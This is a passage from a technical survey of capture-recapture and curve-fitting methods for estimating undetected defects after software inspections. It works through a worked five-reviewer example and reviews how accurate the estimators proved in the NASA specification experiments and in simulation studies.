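In Mills's version of the method, seeded defects replace A's findings. Suppose someone plants 12 defects in the specification and gives it to B, who does not know which defects are planted. B reports 6 of the planted defects and 10 real ones. Since B found half of the planted defects, B presumably found half of the real ones too, which gives an estimate of 20 real defects, 10 of them still undetected.

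The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the same result. The 12 planted defects are the first count, B's 16 findings are the second, and the 6 planted defects that B found are the overlap. The estimated total is 12 × 16 / 6 = 32, or 20 after subtracting the planted defects. Planting defects requires only one reviewer, and the number planted is known exactly. But someone has to invent the defects and later remove every one that B missed.

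According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others objected in 1984 that planted defects are easier to find than real ones, arguing that natural defects are difficult to imitate. If B finds 9 of the 12 planted defects but still only half of the real ones, the estimated number of real defects falls from 20 to 13.3. About 3 would then seem to remain undetected, when the true number is 10.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* gives some evidence against this objection. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions of them, each with one planted error. They then measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programs' own errors ranged from easy to very hard to locate, so the researchers concluded that the two kinds were about equally difficult.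 But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, which makes an estimate from a handful of planted errors unreliable. Occasionally, a planted error also corrected a real one.

This result may not carry over to inspections. An error that rarely makes a program fail could still be obvious to someone reading the code, and a requirements document cannot be run at all. Omissions are particularly difficult because someone can plant one only by deleting a passage that the author thought to include. The real omissions may concern things that neither the author nor the person planting defects has considered.

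Planting suitable defects also becomes harder as the real ones become fewer. *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance* concludes that the method does not work at all in the final phase of testing, because it is very difficult to make enough bugs equivalent to those that remain. Earlier tests have by then removed most of the bugs that are easy to find, so the planted ones would have to be as hard to find as those that are left.

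Using reviewer A's findings instead of planted defects avoids having to imitate real defects, though A's findings will tend to be the defects that are easier to find.

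## Estimates from three or more reviewers

### Who found what

The Lincoln-Petersen formula compares two lists, but most inspections have more than two reviewers. Suppose five reviewers, V to Z, read a specification separately and find 17 different defects between them. The table shows which defects each reviewer found.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 | D8 | D9 | D10 | D11 | D12 | D13 | D14 | D15 | D16 | D17 | Total |
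|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | | x | x | | | | | | | 10 |
| W | x | x | x | x | | x | x | | | | | x | x | | | | | 8 |
| X | x | x | x | | x | x | | | x | | | | | x | | | | 7 |
| Y | x | x | | x | | | | x | | | | | | | x | x | | 6 |
| Z | x | | x | | x | | | | x | | | | | | | | x | 5 |

Eight of the defects (D10 to D17) are singletons, meaning only one reviewer found each. Two reviewers found each of 3 others, three found each of another 3, four found each of 2, and all five found the remaining 1.

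We could apply the Lincoln-Petersen formula to each of the ten pairs of reviewers. V and W found six of the same defects, so their estimate is 10 × 8 / 6 = 13.3, which is too low because the group found 17. Seven of the ten pairs give an estimate below 17, and the average over all ten is 16.9.

Better methods use the whole table at once. Padberg explains in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* that these methods reduce the table to a few counts, apply a probability model with an unknown total number of defects, and find the total that best fits the counts. The models differ in what they allow to vary.

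### Four models

The capture-recapture models come from wildlife biology. *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978) describes a family of models for studies in which biologists set traps on several occasions. Briand and colleagues identify four that suit inspections, with each reviewer treated as one trapping occasion.

| Model | The chance of finding a defect | What it allows |
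|---|---|---|
| M0 | is the same for every reviewer and defect | No differences |
| Mt | depends on the reviewer | Some reviewers are better than others |
| Mh | depends on the defect | Some defects are harder than others |
| Mth | is a reviewer's number times a defect's number | Both |

The t in Mt stands for time, because the chance of catching an animal can vary from day to day. For example, traps catch fewer small mammals on wet days because the animals stay in shelter. The h in Mh stands for heterogeneity. The Lincoln-Petersen formula belongs to Mt because it lets the two reviewers differ in skill but assumes that all defects are equally easy to find.

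Biologists also have models for animals that change their behaviour after being caught, for example because they liked the bait. Briand and colleagues leave these models out because their estimates depend on the order of the trapping occasions, and reviewers who work in parallel have no natural order.

Even Mth, the most general of the four models, does not allow for reviewers who specialise. It multiplies one number for the reviewer by one for the defect, so a reviewer who is twice as likely as a colleague to find one defect must be twice as likely to find every other defect. This excludes pairs in which one reviewer is better at finding contradictions and the other at finding omissions. Such pairs are common in projects that use perspective-based reading, where each reviewer reads the document from the viewpoint of a different user, such as a tester or a designer.

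Suppose a document contains 10 contradictions and 10 omissions. One reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each contradiction and a 20% chance of finding each omission, and the other has the reverse. Each will find 10 defects on average, but only 3.2 of those will be the same, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about 31 defects, when there are actually 20.

### What uneven difficulty does to the estimate

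Variation between defects has the opposite effect and is much harder to avoid. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, cites a study in which Carothers could not make animals equally easy to catch even by randomising the trap locations. No one can randomise a specification in this way, so some of its defects will always be easier to find than others.

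Suppose a document has 10 easy defects, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. On average, a reviewer finds 8 easy defects and 2 hard ones. With two reviewers, both find an average of 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 of the easy defects and 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 of the hard ones, or 6.6 in all. The estimate is therefore 10 × 10 / 6.6, or about 15, when the true total is 30. The two lists contain 13.4 different defects on average, so the estimate implies that fewer than 2 remain undetected, when nearly 17 do.

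The error arises because the second reviewer finds 66% of the defects on the first reviewer's list but only 17% of the defects missing from it. The formula assumes these two percentages are equal. Although the reviewers work independently, their lists overlap as if one had copied from the other.

More reviewers do not solve the problem if the model still treats all defects alike. Five reviewers of this document would find about 18 defects, including almost all of the easy ones, and the M0 estimate of the total would be less than 19. The easy defects appear on nearly every list, which makes the reviewers seem so thorough that all five could have missed hardly any defects.

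The same calculation for reviewers V to Z shows how M0 works. They made 36 findings, or 7.2 each. If the document contains N defects, a reviewer's chance of finding any one of them is about 7.2 / N, and the chance that all five miss it is (1 − 7.2/N)^5. The expected number of different defects found is then

N × [1 − (1 − 7.2/N)^5]

This equals 17 when N is 18.6, so M0 implies that 1.6 defects remain. Mt allows for differences in skill by using the five separate totals instead of their average, and it gives nearly the same estimate, 18.5.

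Neither model fits the table well. With 18.6 defects and a 39% chance of finding each, we would expect about 5 defects with one finder, 6 with exactly two, and 1.4 with four or more. The actual counts were 8, 3 and 3. An excess of defects with one finder and with four or more is typical of a document with some easy defects and some hard ones, though 17 defects are too few to rule out chance. The M0 and Mt estimates do not reflect this pattern because they use only the length of each reviewer's list and the number of different defects.

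### The jackknife

The jackknife is a general statistical technique that recalculates a result with part of the data left out. In *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978), Burnham and Overton used it to build an estimator for Mh that makes no assumption about how many animals are easy or hard to catch.

To see how it works, leave out each of the five reviewers in turn. A defect disappears from the merged list only if it is a singleton and its finder is the one left out. With 8 singletons and 5 reviewers, the list loses 8 / 5 = 1.6 defects on average, so four reviewers find 15.4. Similar calculations for smaller groups give the following averages:

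| Reviewers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different defects found | 7.2 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 17 |

The jackknife extends this row to infinitely many reviewers. In its simplest form, the first-order jackknife, the number of undetected defects is assumed to be inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. Four reviewers would then miss 5/4 as many defects as five. The difference is 1.6 defects, so five reviewers must have missed four times that, or 6.4. The estimated total is 17 + 6.4 = 23.4. For k reviewers, the formula is

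estimated total = different defects found + (k − 1)/k × singletons

If the undetected defects really did decline in this way, the fourth reviewer would have added 2.7 defects, but the actual average gain was 1.9. The gains are shrinking more slowly than the first-order formula assumes, which suggests that more defects remain. The second-order jackknife allows for this by adding a term that depends on the square of the number of reviewers and fitting the averages for three, four and five. Its formula also uses the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found:

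estimated total = different defects found + (2k − 3)/k × singletons − (k − 2)²/(k(k − 1)) × defects with two finders

For V to Z this gives 17 + 1.4 × 8 − 0.45 × 3 = 26.9. A third-order version gives 29.0. Higher orders can follow the curve more closely, but they multiply the singletons by larger numbers, so a chance difference of one singleton changes the estimate more.

Burnham and Overton (1979), in *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals*, therefore select one estimator from the sequence with a test that moves to the next order only if the estimate changes by more than chance would explain. For V to Z, the test narrowly rejects the first order and stops at the second. Ashbridge and Goudie (2000), in *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations*, cite advice to treat this procedure with some caution and use the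 first or second order when the population is small and its members are hard to catch.

The first-order formula assumes a convenient approximation, which is nearly right if detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An even spread is close to the straight line that Kantorowitz and colleagues drew through the results of their N-fold experiments. With that spread and five reviewers, the estimate would be about 3% too low on average. But if a document had 20 defects and every reviewer had a 40% chance of finding each, both the first-order and second-order jackknife estimates would average about 22.6.

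The first-order jackknife formula also can never add more defects than there are singletons. With two reviewers it adds half the singletons, so it always produces an estimate, but that estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number found. For the two reviewers who found 12 and 10 defects with none in common, it adds half of the 22 singletons and gives 33, while Chapman's formula gave 142.

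### Chao's lower bound

Chao's estimator uses only the defects that one or two reviewers found. A defect that nearly everyone found provides little information about the ones that nobody found, whereas a defect that only one reviewer found was almost missed.

Suppose first that all the defects are equally hard, with detection probability p, and call p / (1 − p) the odds. With five reviewers, the expected number of singletons is 5 times the odds times the number of undetected defects. The expected number of defects with two finders is 2 times the odds times the number of singletons. V to Z have 8 singletons and 3 defects with two finders, so the odds are 3 / (2 × 8), or 0.19, which corresponds to a detection probability of 16%. The number of undetected defects is then 8 / (5 × 0.1875), or 8.5. In general,

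undetected defects = (k − 1)/k × singletons² / (2 × defects with two finders)

If the defects differ in difficulty, those that nobody found tend to be harder to find than the singletons, and the singletons tend to be harder than those with two finders. The odds calculated from the singletons and the defects with two finders are therefore too high for the undetected defects, and the formula underestimates their number. Chao's result is thus a lower bound, and it is exact, on average, only if all the defects are equally hard to find.

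Chao's original paper derived a simpler form, without the factor (k − 1)/k, for many samples and low detection probabilities. For V to Z, the simpler form adds 8² / (2 × 3) = 10.7 defects, for a total of 27.7. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) includes the factor, which reduces the total to 25.5. The factor matters most when there are few reviewers; with two, it halves the estimated number of undetected defects. The paper also gives a version for when no defect was found by exactly two reviewers, since the usual formula would then divide by zero.

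The bound holds for the average over many inspections, but any one inspection can by chance produce too many singletons and an estimate well above the true total. Chao's reanalysis of a study of Edinburgh taxis indicates how large the error can be. Carothers had treated the city's 420 taxis as a wild population and recorded which ones appeared in repeated samples. Chao took 14 subsets of these data, each with five samples, and compared the simple form with the jackknife.

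In one subset, 109 taxis turned up once, 24 twice and 3 three times. The jackknife gave 325 and Chao's estimator 384. Over the 14 subsets, the jackknife averaged about 285 and Chao's estimator about 399, much closer to the true number, 420. But in a subset where 78 taxis turned up once and only 5 twice, Chao's estimator gave 691. Only one of the jackknife's 14 confidence intervals contained the true number, compared with 13 of the wider intervals that Chao recommends.

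These results do not show that Chao's estimator is better for inspections. A taxi had a 4% to 12% chance of appearing in a sample, so most of the taxis that appeared did so only once or twice, and Chao designed the method for such data. Reviewers often have a much better chance of finding a defect, and Chao warns that the method fails when the average probability is relatively large. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most software engineering studies recommended the jackknife.

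### An estimate that uses the reviewers' totals as well

The jackknife and Chao's estimator both apply to Mh and ignore how many defects each reviewer found. In 1992, Chao and colleagues published an estimator for Mth that starts from coverage. Coverage is the share of all defects that have been found, weighted so that easy defects count for more. For example, coverage is 80% if the defects on the merged list account for 80% of the sum of all detection probabilities.

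A simple estimate of coverage is 1 minus the share of findings that are singletons. V to Z made 36 findings, and 8 were singletons, so their coverage is about 78%. If all the defects were equally hard to find, the total would be 17 / 0.78, or about 22. The estimator then adds a correction for heterogeneity, based on how much more the reviewers' findings overlap than their individual totals would predict. The correction is 4.7, which brings the total to 26.5.

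### Why the estimates disagree

The next table compares the estimates for V to Z with those for the document with 10 easy and 20 hard defects. The second column uses the average counts that five reviewers of that document would produce.

| Estimator | Reviewers V to Z | 10 easy and 20 hard defects |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| First-order jackknife | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Second-order jackknife | 26.9 | 26.6 |
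| Chao, with the factor (k − 1)/k | 25.5 | 27.1 |
| Chao, simple form | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Coverage | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| True total | unknown | 30 |

For V to Z, the estimated number of undetected defects ranges from 1.6 to 10.7, although every estimate comes from the same 36 findings. The estimates differ because the estimators use different assumptions about the defects that no reviewer found. The large number of singletons makes it more likely that the document has a group of defects that are especially hard to find, in which case the reviewers may have missed more than a third of all defects. If there is no such group, M0 may be right and the work is almost finished.

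All the estimates in the second column are below 30. The estimators that allow for heterogeneity close between about half and nearly all of the gap between M0's estimate and 30, but they rank in a different order than in the first column, so no estimator is reliably the most cautious.

Each estimate also has its own uncertainty, so the gap between them is not a margin of error. An approximate 95% interval for the first-order jackknife runs from 17 to 30, and Chao's recommended interval for the simple form runs from 19 to 69. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) noted in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most research on inspections had looked only at point estimates.

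The simple form has such a wide interval partly because it squares the number of singletons and divides by a small number. Suppose someone decides that two of the 8 singletons are the same defect, which two reviewers described in different words. That leaves 16 defects, including 6 singletons and 4 with two finders, and Chao's estimate falls from 27.7 to 20.5. The first-order jackknife falls only from 23.4 to 20.8.

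Estimators disagree similarly on real animal populations. Ashbridge and Goudie applied 14 estimators to a study in which biologists caught 102 meadow voles over five trapping occasions. M0 gave 103, the first-order jackknife 125 and the jackknife order chosen by the test 142. The true number is unknown. For a chipmunk population usually taken to number 82, the estimates ranged from 73 to 87, but that study had 13 trapping occasions. Otis and colleagues suggest at least five occasions, and many inspections have fewer than five reviewers.

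The estimators agree more closely on how many new defects the next reviewer would find than on how many defects exist. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the number of bugs that exist and the number that people will encounter in a given period. For V to Z, M0 implies that a sixth reviewer of similar ability would find 0.6 new defects on average, and the jackknife and Chao's formula imply between 1.1 and 1.3. The estimators disagree mostly about defects so hard to find that it would take many more reviewers to reveal them.

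### Fitting a curve to the findings

Software engineers have also developed methods specifically for inspections. In *Defect Content Estimations from Review Data*, Wohlin and Runeson (1998) proposed the detection profile method, which does not use a probability model. It plots the defects in order of how many reviewers found each one, from most to fewest, and extends a curve through the points to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed.

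For V to Z, the first point has a height of 5, the next two have a height of 4, and the last eight have a height of 1. The method fits a curve that declines exponentially, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the heights. Here the curve is approximately

number of finders = 4.9 × e^(−0.113 × position)

An exponential curve never reaches zero, so the method stops at the last position where its height is at least 0.5, halfway between one finder and none. Here that is position 20, so the estimate is 20 defects, 3 of them undetected.

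The plot is easy to explain to a project manager, but the estimate depends on the shape of a curve beyond the last data point. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give an example from a NASA specification in which the reviewers found 13 of 15 defects. At least two reviewers found each of the 13, which suggests that few defects were missed, but the fitted curve was still well above 0.5 at the thirteenth defect and did not fall that low until about the twenty-eighth.

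They therefore use a straight line unless at least as many defects have one finder as have two, at least as many have two as have three, and so on. V to Z have counts of 8, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so they keep the exponential curve. A straight line would have given an estimate of 15 defects, fewer than the reviewers found. If every defect has the same number of finders, neither the curve nor the line works, because both are horizontal and never reach 0.5.

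The same paper also combines the two approaches, using the curve's estimate when the curve fits closely and the fit is statistically significant, and the jackknife estimate otherwise. For V to Z, this rule gives 20 rather than 26.9. A curve that closely fits the defects found may not extend accurately to the undetected ones, so the rule needs testing on documents with a known total.

### Sorting defects into groups

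Another approach keeps the simpler models but applies them to groups of similar defects. If the defects in a group are about equally hard to find, heterogeneity within it should do little harm. Nobody knows how hard each defect is to find, so Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, used the number of reviewers who found it as a guide. Briand and colleagues describe two of the 1995 paper's rules, called filters. The percentage filter puts defects found by more than a chosen percentage of reviewers in one group and the rest in another. The extreme filter separates the singletons from the rest.

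With a threshold of 50%, the percentage filter puts 6 of the defects found by reviewers V to Z in the easy group and 11 in the hard group. M0 estimates 6 defects in the easy group, all of them already found, and about 23 in the hard group, for a total of 29. Without the filter, the M0 estimate was 18.6.

This is an improvement if the document has many hard defects, but the filter can also classify some defects as harder to find when all are equally hard. Suppose a document has 20 defects, and each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of finding each one. By chance, three or more reviewers will find some of the defects, and only one or two will find others. The filter then treats the defects found by only one or two reviewers as hard, and the estimated total rises to about 23.

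The result also depends on the threshold. With the extreme filter, defects found by only one reviewer have no overlap from which to estimate anything. Wohlin and colleagues added a factor based on experience, and Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, present a version that sets the filter from earlier data. An organisation without records of similar inspections cannot use this version.

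### Reviewers who collaborate or specialise

All of these capture-recapture models assume that the reviewers work independently. Ebrahimi (1997), in *On the statistical analysis of the number of errors remaining*, dropped that assumption by extending Mt to allow for reviewers who collaborate or specialise, so the extended model covers the case that Mth does not. Briand and colleagues left it out of their comparison because their reviewers had neither collaborated nor specialised, and they expected it to give almost the same answers as Mt. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, proposed another method, which uses the correlations between the reviewers' findings.

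Models that allow for dependence between reviewers need more than two reviewers or some additional assumption. Two reviewers provide three counts: the defects that only the first found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. Mt already has three unknowns, which are the total number of defects and the two reviewers' detection probabilities. Adding a fourth for dependence gives more unknowns than the three counts can determine.

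Five reviewers provide far more information, since there are 31 possible combinations of reviewers who could find a given defect. But with only 17 defects, most combinations have none, and a large overlap between two reviewers may still mean either that they influenced each other or that both found the easy defects. In the document with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the reviewers never spoke to each other, yet each found defects the other had found about four times as often as defects the other had missed.

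## How accurate the estimates were when the true count was known

The estimators disagreed about reviewers V to Z, and nobody could tell from the five lists alone which estimator was right. To test them, researchers need a document whose defects they already know. Eick and colleagues had no such document in 1992, when they estimated totals for inspections that had mostly found between 20 and 50 defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues wrote in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997) that nobody had yet compared such estimates with the true number of defects in a real software document. They made the comparison with data from NASA and published an enlarged version of the study in 2000.

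### The NASA inspections

The data came from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, which other researchers had designed to compare ways of reading a specification. Twelve software professionals took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Nearly all of them read two documents, one about NASA's satellite ground software and one about a cash machine or a parking garage. The reviewers worked alone and held no meetings. Briand and colleagues used only the session in which the reviewers read in their usual way.

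| Specification | Year | Reviewers | Known defects | Found by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 1994 | 6 | 29 | 20 |
| Cash machine | 1995 | 8 | 29 | 22 |
| Parking garage | 1994 | 6 | 27 | 17 |
| Parking garage | 1995 | 6 | 27 | 21 |
| NASA A | 1994 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| NASA A | 1995 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| NASA B | 1994 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| NASA B | 1995 | 6 | 15 | 13 |

The last column comes from Padberg, who counts one more defect in the cash-machine and parking-garage documents than Briand and colleagues do. Some sentences changed between the two experiments because the first had exposed ambiguities, so Briand and colleagues treated the two versions of each specification as separate documents.

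The specifications were 16 to 27 pages long and had so few defects that each one was 3% to 7% of the total. Biologists usually test the same estimators on simulated populations of 100 to 400 animals. The researchers also counted only defects they already knew about, so the study does not show how false alarms would affect the estimates.

The researchers formed "virtual inspections" by combining the defect lists of reviewers who had read the same document, to see how the number of reviewers affects accuracy. Six reviewers can form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Across the eight documents this gave 139 pairs, 211 groups of three, 195 of four, 113 of five and 41 of six. They applied every estimator to each group and compared the results with the known total.

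The hundreds of virtual inspections provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same few reviewers. A group of reviewers 1, 2 and 3 will give much the same result as a group of reviewers 1, 2 and 4. The statistical tests therefore used one result per document, which left a sample of eight. Even eight overstates the amount of independent evidence, since the sample consisted of two versions each of four documents.

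### Two or three reviewers

With two or three reviewers, the estimates were usually far too low. The table gives the median relative error.

| Estimator | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife | −52% | −28% |

For the cash-machine specification, an error of −52% would mean an estimate of about 14 defects instead of 29. In the Bosch study by El Emam and colleagues, the developers' own guesses had a median error of zero, though the items were much smaller.

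The jackknife could hardly have done well with two reviewers, because its estimate cannot exceed one and a half times the number of defects they found. Even if their lists don't overlap, two reviewers must find at least two thirds of the defects for the estimate to reach the true total. A third reviewer finds more defects and also raises the limit on the estimate, because the second-order formula can then add as many defects as were found by only one reviewer.

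M0 did best with two reviewers, even though it makes the least realistic assumptions. The researchers called this surprising, but the arithmetic explains much of it. For two reviewers, Mt is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, and M0 differs only in replacing both counts with their average. If the reviewers find 14 and 6 defects and share 4, Mt gives 14 × 6 / 4 = 21 and M0 gives 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. M0 is never lower than Mt, so it is at least as close to the true count whenever both are too low, but it isn't reliably accurate. In simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger, M0 was typically 143% too high when one reviewer had an 81% chance of finding each defect and the other had a 9% chance.

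The comparison with M0 and Mt is also slightly unfair to the jackknife. In 27 of the 139 pairs, the reviewers had no defects in common, so M0 and Mt gave no estimate and only the jackknife's median includes those pairs. Such pairs have usually found few defects, which makes the jackknife's estimate especially low. Most of the 27 pairs came from the two NASA specifications, where 29% of all pairs had no defects in common.

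### Why the researchers recommended four reviewers

Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% too large for practical use, though they admitted that any such limit is somewhat subjective. They also rejected estimators that were occasionally very far off. With fewer than four reviewers, no estimator met both conditions.

Chao's estimator for Mh had a small median error even with two reviewers, but some of its estimates were far too high. The largest error with two reviewers was 307%, which for a document with 15 defects means an estimate of 61. The simple form of the formula gives this result when two reviewers find 11 defects between them, with only one in common, because it estimates 10² / 2 = 50 undetected defects when there are really 4. With three reviewers, one of Chao's estimators produced an estimate fifteen times the true number. The researchers suggested comparing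 Chao's estimates with those of other estimators and distrusting them if they were more than about 50% higher.

With four or more reviewers, the estimators for Mh had median errors of between 5% and 16%. M0 and the usual version of Mt still considerably underestimated the number of defects. Allowing for differences between defects improved accuracy with both four and five reviewers, but allowing for differences between reviewers added little, possibly because all the reviewers were NASA professionals of broadly similar ability. The researchers warned that this last result might not hold where companies use inspections to train junior engineers.

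They recommended the jackknife because it was about as accurate as Chao's estimator for Mh and more dependable. It always produced an estimate when there were four or more reviewers and at least 12 defects in the document. With four reviewers and fewer than 12 defects, it failed to produce one in 1% of cases, compared with 20% for Chao's estimator and 16% for the coverage estimator. Chao's original formula needs at least one defect that exactly two reviewers found, and a small document may have none.

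However, the median error understates how far off the jackknife was on a typical document, because overestimates for some documents cancel out underestimates for others. The average size of its error across the eight documents, whether high or low, was 24% with four reviewers and about 15% with five. By that measure, four reviewers would not have met the 20% limit.

Individual estimates varied even more. In an earlier analysis that used only the NASA specifications, Briand and colleagues found that with four reviewers, the middle half of the jackknife's errors spanned 43 percentage points. With five reviewers, it spanned 20 points, but the worst overestimate was 87%, an estimate of 28 defects in a document that had 15.

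Four reviewers is therefore a rule of thumb for one set of documents, and a stricter or looser limit on the error would have changed the number. Briand and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Miller in which some models worked reasonably well with three reviewers, and they suggest that the number of defects may explain the difference. An organisation that usually inspects with two people would need to double its effort to follow the recommendation, though Briand and colleagues point out that other research on inspections favours teams of three to five.

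### Documents with fewer defects

The researchers also tested whether the estimates get worse when a document contains few defects. They deleted defects from the data at random until between 6 and 24 were left, then recalculated the estimates for groups of four and six reviewers. Chao's estimators became much more accurate as the number of defects rose from 6 to 12. Beyond 12, the median error changed little for any estimator, though very large overestimates became rarer. For example, the coverage estimator was typically 8% too low with 12 defects and 4% too low with 24, an error of one defect in both cases.

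The estimators did not need hundreds of defects in this test, which is reassuring. But the reviewers had read documents that contained all the defects, and the researchers removed some of them only afterwards. Someone who reads a document with fewer defects might get bored and stop looking, or might have more time for the difficult ones. Either would change the detection probabilities, which the test assumed would stay the same.

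### Whether curve fitting did better

Wohlin and Runeson designed the detection profile method to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the capture-recapture models. When they introduced it, its average error was smaller than Mt's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On the NASA specifications, an exponential curve overestimated the number of defects by up to 140% with four reviewers. Replacing the curve with a straight line when the counts were out of order reduced the worst overestimate to 40%. Briand and colleagues still concluded that the improved method was no more accurate overall than the best capture-recapture models.

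The rule that uses the curve when it fits closely and the jackknife otherwise was more successful. With four or more reviewers, it was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided their extreme errors, but with two or three it was still badly biased. The researchers chose the rule after looking at plots of the same estimates they then tested it on, so it could perform worse on new documents. However, moving the cut-off for a close fit made little difference to the results, and the researchers called for tests on other data.

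### Correcting an estimate by past errors

In the 2000 study, Briand and colleagues tried to correct the estimates for their usual error, and the correction failed. Such a correction would, for example, double the estimate from two reviewers if such estimates were usually half the true number. They had suggested in 1997 that this kind of correction might make the estimators usable with small teams.

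The estimate for each document was divided by one plus the median relative error on the other seven. If those seven estimates were typically 50% too low, the new estimate was divided by 0.5, which doubled it. A company would likewise have to use old inspections to correct a new one.

Across all the documents together, the median error of the corrected estimates was close to zero. With three reviewers, more than half of the corrected M0 and jackknife estimates were within 20% of the true number, but with two reviewers the estimates were spread too widely to be useful. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor also multiplies the differences between them, so the variance grows with the square of the factor. For the jackknife with two reviewers, the factor was nearly two, which multiplied the variance by 3.7. The estimates that needed the most correction therefore lost the most precision.

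The results for single documents were worse. A fixed correction factor works only if the estimates are all wrong by about the same percentage, and in the NASA data they were not. If the correction doubles every estimate, for example, one that was 70% too low will still be 40% too low, and one that was exactly right will be 100% too high.

The two versions of the NASA A specification show how large the differences were. In 1994, six reviewers together found only 6 of the 18 defects. Even if each had been found by only one reviewer, the first-order jackknife would have estimated no more than 11, so the estimate had to be multiplied by at least 1.6 to reach the true count. In 1995, seven reviewers found all 15 defects in the revised version. No estimate can be lower than the number found, so multiplying by the same factor would have given at least 24. Even a correction factor taken from an earlier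 version of the same document would therefore have been badly misleading.

Padberg considered both capture-recapture and curve fitting too unreliable for practice and used past inspections differently. His method uses the share of defects that earlier groups found and how much the individual reviewers differed to work out which defect totals would make the new inspection resemble the old ones. It also gives a confidence level for each estimate. Padberg tested it on the NASA experiments, including the sessions with a special reading technique. For half of the inspections, the average error was 6.6%. He discarded the estimates for the other half because their confidence levels were low.

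Padberg's method can withhold an unreliable estimate, whereas the other methods give no indication that a particular estimate is far off. But the test favoured the method, because when Padberg estimated the defects in one inspection of the cash-machine specification, the records of past inspections included three others of the same specification. A company inspecting a new document would have to rely on less similar records.

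### When the estimates were too high

Most studies found that Mt underestimates the number of defects. Wohlin and colleagues found this in 1995 using a text planted with 38 spelling and grammar errors. The percentage filter, with a threshold of 40%, raised the estimate but left it too low, and the extreme filter made it too high. A text with spelling mistakes is a weak substitute for a specification, since a reader can spot a misspelled word without knowing what the document should contain.

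In 1998, Runeson and Wohlin had people inspect C programs with between 16 and 35 defects, and this time Mt consistently overestimated the number. According to Briand and colleagues, Runeson and Wohlin attributed this to the reviewers having found nearly all the defects. That makes sense, because an estimate can't be lower than the number of defects found, so if reviewers have found them all, it can only be right or too high.

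Such an overestimate can be small. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of finding each of 20 defects, and together they find all 20. M0 would typically estimate about 20.6, because five such reviewers would normally miss about one defect in 32. The estimate is reasonable given the reviewers' lists, and it is too high only because the reviewers were slightly lucky.

Runeson and Wohlin's correction based on earlier inspections gave significantly better results than Mt alone, which seems to conflict with the failure of the NASA correction. The most likely explanation is that their inspections were similar to each other. If reviewers find nearly everything each time, the error of one inspection predicts the error of the next well. The NASA groups, by contrast, found anywhere from a third of the defects to all of them.

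Studies also disagree about the jackknife. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, simulated five reviewers and documents with 100 defects, some easier to find than others. Mt performed better than the jackknife, whose estimates tended to be much too high. Mt's estimates were usually too low, but they improved when the defects were sorted into groups of similar difficulty. Briand and colleagues did not find that the jackknife overestimated so severely in the NASA data. They suggested that real inspections with few defects depart further from the models' assumptions than simulations do.

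The jackknife's error depends heavily on how hard the defects are to find. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of finding any given defect, the first-order jackknife will be about 12% too high on average and the second-order jackknife about 20% too high. If many defects are very hard to find, both will be too low. The error also depends on the number of defects, because the test that chooses the order has more evidence with 100 defects than with 15 and will move to higher orders more readily. A simulation with 100 moderately difficult defects and a real document with 15, some nearly invisible, could therefore easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same estimator.

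### A more favourable verdict on two reviewers

El Emam and Laitenberger had both worked on the NASA study that recommended using at least four reviewers, but they later challenged that recommendation. They simulated inspections with two reviewers and concluded that Chapman's formula was a reasonable choice. Their report appeared in 1999 and the journal version in 2001.

El-Emam and Laitenberger varied the skill of the two reviewers, the share of difficult defects and how difficult those defects were, which gave 48 conditions. Of the six estimators they compared, only Chapman's formula never failed. Its median error was zero or negative in every condition, and within 20% of the true count in 16 of them. In the other 32, it typically underestimated the count by more than 20%, so it would not have passed the test that Briand and colleagues applied to the NASA data.

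The simulation and the NASA study therefore agree more about the size of the errors than their conclusions suggest. El-Emam and Laitenberger attributed their different conclusion to the wider range of conditions they could simulate. But they also judged the formula mainly by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting the document again, which is an easier test. Suppose a company wants its inspections to find at least 57% of the defects, and two reviewers find 20 out of 30. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low, but the company will still correctly conclude that the inspection was good enough.

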